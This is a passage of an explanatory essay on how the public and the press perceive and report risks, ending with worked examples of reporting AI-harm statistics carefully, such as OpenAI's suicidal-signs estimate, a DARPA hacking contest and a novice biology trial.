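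The media gave dramatic deaths too much prominence in all three countries. People's estimates showed the same distortion only in the American data from 1978. Pachur measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The American data favoured a difference between estimates for dramatic and undramatic deaths by about 8 to 1, while the German and Swiss data each favoured no difference by nearly 5 to 1. The three datasets combined favoured no difference by about 7 to 1.

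Pachur's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", is still a little too strong. When he added eight more datasets that had estimates but no measure of media coverage, the evidence only slightly favoured no difference. In one version of that analysis, people slightly overrated the more dramatic deaths. Comparing ranks also misses some errors, because doubling every estimate leaves the order unchanged. It seems that any general tendency to overestimate dramatic deaths is small and that nobody has shown it reliably.

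Whether people seem to overestimate a danger depends on how they are asked about it. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group estimated that flu killed 393 of every 100,000 people who caught it. Another group, told that 80 million people caught flu each year, estimated that 4,800 of them died, or 6 per 100,000. The first estimate is more than 60 times the second.

In Pachur's analysis, the best predictor of people's estimates was how many cases they could recall among their relatives, friends and acquaintances. That is a sensible guide to heart disease, but most people know nobody harmed by a technology that came out last year and have little to go on besides the news. The list of 41 causes was also drawn up in the 1970s, so the results may not apply to such a technology. Pachur notes that the media can affect how worried people are and which problems they discuss,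 even if their estimates of deaths stay the same.

### How alarm grows as people pass it on

Newspapers are only one way concern spreads. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why hazards that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. They compared society to an amplifier. An accident or a study produces a signal, and scientists, reporters, campaigners, officials and neighbours each pass it on, making some parts louder and others quieter. The public's response then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new laws, which produce more news.

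The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and probably killed few people, if any, but it led to stricter rules and higher costs for reactors far beyond Pennsylvania. Conversely, officials and companies can play down a hazard until hardly anyone hears of it.

The social amplification of risk framework is useful for describing what happened after an event, but it doesn't predict which events will cause growing public concern. The word "amplification" also implies that there was a correct level of concern to begin with, and Kasperson and colleagues started from the experts' assessment. If the experts underestimated the risk, the greater public concern may be a correction.

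In 1999 Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor, proposed a more specific mechanism, the availability cascade. It builds on the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman's name for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A cascade can grow in two ways:

- People with little information of their own rely on what others seem to believe. If two colleagues repeat a figure, a third may assume that they checked it, and a fourth then hears it from three people.
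- People who have doubts keep quiet to protect their reputations. Carl Bialik's remark that child protection has no natural critic describes this kind of pressure.

Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more common, which leads to further repetition. Kuran and Sunstein called the campaigners who deliberately start this process "availability entrepreneurs".

One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases was Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported on a study by an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which estimated that eating treated food in early childhood would give about one in 4,200 preschool children cancer. Apple sales fell, some schools stopped serving apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the market within months. Government estimates of the risk were lower, and Kuran and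 Sunstein considered the reaction far out of proportion. Defenders of the campaign reply that the Environmental Protection Agency also regarded a breakdown product of Alar as a probable cause of cancer and had already decided to act.

Cases like this show that a cascade can happen, but Kuran and Sunstein chose them because public alarm had been intense. We can't say how often a frightening number starts a cascade without knowing how many similar warnings failed to start one. Kuran and Sunstein also accepted that cascades can do good by drawing attention to a danger officials have neglected.

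### Are frightening figures shared more?

Experiments support part of this account. In 2015 Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues gave the first person in a chain of ten information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical, and each person described it to the next. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people adjusted them to fit their existing opinions. Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills reported a similar experiment in 2018 that compared a dreaded subject, nuclear power, with a less dreaded one, food additives. Messages on both subjects became more negative as people passed them on, especially those about nuclear power. Showing people the original balanced text again did not undo the change.

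The evidence from social media is larger in scale but harder to interpret. In a 2018 study of about 126,000 chains of Twitter posts from 2006 to 2017, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found that users were 70% more likely to share false stories than true ones. The false stories were more novel compared with what users had recently seen, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. But the researchers studied only stories that fact-checkers had examined, and fact-checkers mostly choose claims that are already attracting attention.

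More recent studies have looked at negative news in general. In 2024 Joe Watson and colleagues examined more than 95,000 articles from four news sites and found that social media users were 1.91 times as likely to share negative ones. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed tests in which the website Upworthy had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. They reported in 2023 that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Words expressing sadness also raised the rate, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it.

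Negative news spreads more, but the evidence on fear in particular is mixed. These studies looked at stories, headlines and messages, and none isolated the effect of a statistic. A direct test would be to publish the same story with a high estimate of the danger, a low estimate or none, and count how often people share each version.

Famous dubious statistics can't show whether dread helps figures spread, because we never see the ones that failed to spread. The famous ones also don't all inspire dread. The claim that 50,000 predators were online is a nearly perfect example of dread, because it involved children and strangers. But the claim that the Internet used 8% of American electricity was surprising without being very frightening, and the letter about addiction to painkillers spread because it was reassuring. It seems likely that people repeat figures that are useful to them, and that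 fear is only one of several things that make a figure useful.

### Is the public wrong, or answering a different question?

Sunstein and Slovic agree that the public and experts rank risks differently, but they disagree about what to do. Sunstein worries that governments will spend money on the risks that frighten voters instead of the ones that kill them. He argues that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. In an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. If a hazard frightens people as the shock did, they may react almost as strongly to a tiny risk as to a large one.

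Dread can itself lead to deaths. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* argues that fear of terrorism can also lead governments to overspend on preventing it while underfunding education and healthcare.

Slovic argues that death counts leave out things people are right to care about. Suppose one technology kills 100 people a year, all of them adults who chose to use it. Another kills nobody for 99 years and then destroys a town of 10,000 people who had opposed it and gained nothing from it. Both average 100 deaths a year, but it isn't irrational to find the second worse. *High impact low probability events* takes the same view, noting that the public considers possible catastrophes, control over the risk and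 threats to future generations, while experts concentrate on estimated deaths.

League members' own estimates support Slovic. In a separate study, they estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than any of the other 29 hazards, but they still rated it the riskiest because they were thinking about a disastrous year.

But some public concerns are predictions, which can be wrong. Slovic and colleagues report that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths. The worst accident so far, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 people within months. In 2005 an international group of agencies estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Other estimates, which cover more of Europe, run to tens of thousands. The opponents correctly expected a serious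 accident but, on the evidence so far, greatly overestimated the deaths.

Sunstein also replies well to the argument about consent, noting that few risks are purely voluntary or involuntary, because the difference depends on how much people know and how hard the risk is to avoid. A commuter with no bus service can't easily avoid driving. If people call a risk involuntary mainly because they dread it, the label gives a regulator no reason to act beyond the dread itself.

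Experts also make mistakes, particularly about what they have left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group, shown a version with half the causes removed, should have raised that share to 46.8% but only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In another test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been less than 1%.

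Both men are right, but about different questions. How many people a technology kills is a question of fact, and dreading the technology doesn't make a bad estimate more accurate. Whether the deaths are acceptable also depends on who takes the risk, who benefits and whether they had a choice. People often argue about whether the deaths are acceptable by exaggerating or minimising how many there are.

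### Harms that have never happened

Counting past deaths works well for estimating the risk of car crashes, which happen every day, but it is of very little use for a disaster that has no precedent. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that reactors were too new, and serious accidents too unlikely, for anyone to estimate the risk from experience. Engineers had to calculate it from models of how the parts might fail, and those models could be incomplete.

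The physicist John Holdren argued that this makes very small probabilities meaningless. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious error and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility of an error. As with reported cybercrime losses, an error in the other direction can't cancel this out.

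The weakness of this argument is that somebody has to supply the 1%. One nuclear analyst complained in 1972 that opponents could defeat any project by imagining a bizarre enough accident. Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have the same problem. The absence of a past extinction does not show that the risk is small, since nobody would be around to record one. The lack of data also does not make a high estimate more credible than a low one.

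Smaller accidents can provide some evidence about whether a risk estimate is right. A government study in 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 for each year that a reactor runs. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred years in total when the core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. If the estimate had been right, the chance of such an accident by then would have been only a few per cent. This was a reason to doubt the estimate, though a single event could have been bad luck. According to Slovic and colleagues, some people thought the accident proved that a catastrophe was possible, while others thought it showed that the safety systems worked.

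## How to report AI harms with calibrated figures

Three Mile Island was a single event, so people could draw opposite lessons from it. A forecaster who has made many predictions is easier to judge, because we can check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happened.

### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose an analyst makes 150 forecasts about AI in one year, such as whether a particular company will disclose a data leak by June.

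| Probability she gave | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 70% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Her low probabilities are about right, but when she says 90%, readers should expect something closer to 70%. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly on 20 forecasts of 90% only about 1% of the time.

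Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In all, 54 of the 150 events happened, or 36%. Someone who answered "36%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell a likely event from an unlikely one. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities:

*Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Despite her overconfidence, the analyst scores 0.197, which is better than the 0.230 scored by the person who always said 36%.

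None of this works for a single unprecedented event. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 and another gives 1%. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the second expert looks slightly better, because she gave 99% to what happened and her colleague gave 90%, a ratio of only 1.1. It would take about 32 independent forecasts like this, all without a catastrophe, to favour the lower probability by 20 to 1.

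We can still score the two experts on related questions with earlier deadlines. That would show whether either habitually exaggerates, though someone who is good at predicting next year's AI products may be bad at predicting disasters. A reporter who quotes the 10% should at least say whose estimate it is and give its deadline.

### Koomey's test and the 0.15%

Most figures about AI harms don't come from forecasters with a track record, so readers need another way to check them. Koomey and colleagues evaluate a figure in three steps. First, they define the terms and the boundaries of the problem. Then they assess the data by checking the source's credibility and possible bias and comparing the figure with independent evidence. Finally, they ask whether the conclusion follows.

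The accuracy of the claim that one megawatt of generating capacity powers 1,000 homes depends on when the homes use electricity and how it is generated. In California, a megawatt could supply about 1,200 homes at their average use but only 600 at peak times. Wind turbines often produce much less than their full capacity, so some grid operators counted only 350 homes per megawatt of wind capacity. The rule gives a rough idea of a power station's size, but it is risky to use when planning a suburb.

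In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people, or 15 in every 10,000 users. Readers need both the share and the count, because the share alone makes the problem sound negligible and the count alone makes it sound like an epidemic.

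The 1.2 million figure counts users in a single week, and multiplying it by 52 doesn't give a yearly total because the same person may appear in many weeks. It counts users whose conversations contained warning signs, not suicide attempts or deaths. OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but that figure includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones, so the two don't measure the same thing. The announcement also left unclear how OpenAI classifies conversations with a novelist working on a scene or someone worried about a friend.

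The data come from OpenAI's own detection system, and outsiders can't repeat the count without access to the conversations. OpenAI called the analysis preliminary and warned that the estimates might change materially. It also explained that a system for finding rare conversations has to accept some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 users have such a conversation in a given week, and that the system detects eight of them but wrongly flags seven of the other 9,990. It would flag 15 users, which matches the published share, but the true share would be a third lower. If the system instead made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, 15 flagged users would mean a true share of 30 in 10,000. OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected for either error. It acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its content-blocking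 software sometimes underestimates how serious a conversation is, so missed cases are a realistic worry too.

Population surveys offer a rough independent check on OpenAI's figure. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If the planning lasts five or six weeks on average, about 0.15% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, the same as OpenAI's share. If it lasts one week, the share would be about 0.03%. But ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many people with a plan would never mention it to a chatbot. So the survey shows that OpenAI's figure isn't absurd, but it can't establish whether the figure is high or low.

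### Causes, attracts or reveals

The third step is the argument, and the 0.15% figure can support very little here. ChatGPT might cause distress or make it worse, it might attract people who are already distressed, or it might simply record thoughts that its users would have had anyway. Telling these explanations apart requires comparisons that OpenAI did not publish.

| Comparison | What it could show |
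|---|---|
| Users and similar non-users, asked the same questions | Whether users are more distressed than other people |
| The same people before and after they start using ChatGPT | Whether they were already distressed when they started |
| People randomly given access, no access or a safer version | Whether ChatGPT changes how many people are distressed |

If 12 in 10,000 non-users were planning suicide in a given week, compared with 15 in 10,000 users, we'd expect about 12 of those 15 cases in any similar group. The extra three could be people who were distressed when they signed up or people the chatbot had harmed. The chatbot might also have helped some users, which would hide part of the harm.

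Only the random comparison could settle this, and it would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12 and 15 in 10,000. Few universities could run a study that large, but a company with 800 million users could. For example, it could release a safer version to a random group first and ask both groups, with their consent, how they were.

OpenAI reported that its latest update had reduced undesirable responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. This figure measures what the model wrote, not what happened to the users. The company also reported that the new model behaved as desired in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models were likely to get them wrong, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The remaining 9% therefore can't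 be applied to the 1.2 million users to claim that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week.

News coverage dropped some of the caveats within days. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) changed "around 0.15%" to "precisely 0.15 percent". The standfirst of heise online's *ChatGPT* referred to "millions of people", although the estimate was closer to one million than two. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did better, giving the share, the count and OpenAI's warning that the numbers were rough, all in a few lines.

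### Percentages, words and ranges

The detection system example used natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one starting group. In percentages, 0.1% of users have such a conversation, and the system detects 80% of those users and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged user is a real case is 8 in 15, or 53%, but few people could work that out from the percentages.

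In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students a set of 15 problems like this. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used probabilities and in 46% when they used natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower success rates, about 4% and 24%. Natural frequencies help, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong, so a reporter should print the answer as well.

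Frequencies have no such advantage for a simple share. In 2011, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz tested several formats for presenting the benefits and harms of drugs on 2,944 American adults, and found that people understood percentages best. A reporter can write "0.15%, or 15 in every 10,000" so that readers can use whichever format they find clearer. Using the same denominator to compare two risks is safer, because a larger numerator can make the smaller risk seem worse, as it did in Yamagishi's study of death rates.

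Readers often misjudge probabilities expressed in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. In a study published in 2009, David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to 223 volunteers, many of whom took the phrase to mean something much lower. The researchers ran a larger version of the experiment, published in 2014, in 24 countries and 17 languages. People again took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, and they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. About a quarter of the answers fell within the IPCC's definitions, rising to about 40% when the sentences also gave the numerical range.

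That is a useful improvement for a few extra characters, though most answers were still outside the range. People's views on climate change also affected how they read the words. Readers on both sides of a dispute about risk can take a vague phrase to mean the number they already had in mind.

A range tells readers more than a vague warning that a number is uncertain, and it seems to reduce their trust less. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust, as many officials fear. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and immigration, presented as a number alone, a number with a range, or a number with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but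 their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

Stronger admissions of uncertainty can reduce trust more. In two trials published in 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues gave people information about whether eye protection worked against COVID-19. People who were told the evidence was low quality trusted the information less than those who were told it was high quality. This response is reasonable, because weak evidence deserves less trust.

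Hiding uncertainty can also reduce trust later. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed 328 British adults either a confident or a cautious government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, followed by information that conflicted with it. Trust fell 0.34 standard deviations further among those who had read the confident version. If answers follow a bell curve, a person from the confident group would lose more trust than a person from the cautious group about 60% of the time. These studies were about health and official statistics, and AI companies may start with less trust to lose.

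### Good and bad habits in one document

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments of the evidence on AI risks, with help from more than 100 experts. Much of their reporting is exemplary. They list gaps in the evidence for each risk, and they state that they drew on work published before December 2025, so later readers know that the newest models are missing. They also handle another of OpenAI's estimates well. They report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, convert this to about 490,000 people, and add that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

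The Decoder converted the same 0.07% to 560,000 people, using a total of 800 million users. Bengio and his co-authors had used an earlier total of 700 million, so anyone who saw only the two counts might think the problem had grown by 70,000 people.

The summaries are worded less carefully than the chapters they summarize. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues write that "one study estimated" that 96% of deepfake videos, which use AI to imitate real people, are pornographic, but in the key points at the start of the same section they write "studies show". The percentage matches one that the company Deeptrace published in 2019 after counting 14,678 videos, years before anyone could make such a video by typing a sentence. If that is the source, the figure is too old to report in the present tense.

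A figure about hacking has more problems. The executive summary reports that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". This was the AI Cyber Challenge, in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had teams build systems to find and repair security flaws without human help. Later in their report, Bengio and colleagues explain that the organisers had put the flaws into the software. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) confirm that most of the flaws were artificial and add that the organisers gave each system ready-made entry points for testing the programs.

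The 77% also reflects the combined work of all seven finalists' systems, not one agent, according to the ACTION AI Institute, whose researchers worked with one of the finalists. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws. The organisers first thought they had planted 70, which gives 77%, but DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they later corrected the number to 63. The correct share is therefore 86%.

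The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. This is arguably the more important result, but it can't be expressed as a percentage because nobody knows how many such flaws the programs contained.

In the key points on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues add that the 77% placed the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. But only 42 teams entered DARPA's contest, and AI systems did all the work in the final. The ranking seems to come from a different event, perhaps one of the contests between AI agents and people described in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. A more accurate and more impressive sentence would be: "In a 2025 contest, seven AI systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real software, as well as 18 flaws that nobody had planted."

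### A result that isn't significant

Bengio and colleagues also cite a test in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested the separate question of whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the Internet, and the rest to use only the Internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus.

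The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

One easy mistake here is to write that AI made novices worse, when two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Another is to conclude that AI doesn't help because the difference was not statistically significant. A non-significant result means the data can't rule out a difference of zero, but they may not rule out a large difference either.

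The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible, roughly, with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates when they planned the trial, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

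Outside experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated both the novices' success and AI's effect on it. Before the results were known, they predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Their predictions could be checked within months, unlike a forecast of catastrophe.

Other results point to a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. Quoting only the second pair could alarm readers unduly, because the researchers compared several tasks in two ways and one significant result could be luck. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

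Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the main measure.

The trial's date matters as much as the interval. Most of the trial used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived when the trial was more than half over. As of December 2026, these models are old and their successors are much more capable. The researchers also switched off the safety filters, so the results don't show how much help an ordinary customer would have received. Two funders, one of them an AI industry group, had representatives on the trial's advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.

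A short account could read: "In a 2025 trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core laboratory tasks. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and it did not test today's models."

### One sentence about child safety, rewritten

The same approach works on claims like "AI produced 1.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material in 2025," which have often appeared in the press. The number is NCMEC's count of reports with any link to AI, not of cases. An accurate version would be, "NCMEC received about 1.5 million child-safety reports linked to AI in 2025. About 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained no usable information, while more than 7,000 involved people making or possessing AI-generated abuse material."

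If there is room for only one number, the 7,000 is better than the 1.5 million, as long as the writer keeps the words "more than" and "reports". The 7,000 are reports of people making or keeping such material, and that number is alarming without exaggeration.

### The case against caveats

The experiments suggest that giving a range does little to weaken a warning, but readers may give up on a sentence with six qualifications. The caveats worth keeping are those that would change the number's size or meaning, such as the fact that organisers had planted the flaws. Advice doesn't need the same hedging as the statistic beside it. Someone thinking about suicide should seek help whether the share of ChatGPT users in that position is 0.1% or 0.3%.

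A more serious worry is that careful people will wait for good data while the danger grows. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, warned in July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and point out that acting too early can also entrench measures that don't work.

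People can state their uncertainty honestly and still act. If a safeguard costs $1 million and the harm would cost $100 million, the safeguard is worth buying as long as it lowers the chance of harm by more than one percentage point. A company that thinks the chance is between 5% and 20%, and that the safeguard would halve it, expects a reduction of at least 2.5 points, so it can decide without a more precise estimate. Several AI developers did something similar in 2025. They added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and they could do so without claiming that the models would.

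Like Holdren's argument about reactors, this one depends on probabilities that somebody still has to supply. Anyone who makes it should say where those probabilities came from and whether the decision would change if they were ten times smaller.

The last objection is that people will take the correction of one figure as proof that the risk isn't real. This does happen, but writers can reduce it by putting the best remaining evidence next to the correction, as the rewritten sentence about child safety does. A correction can also make a danger look larger. The 77% figure for DARPA's contest was wrong, but the correct figure was 86%.
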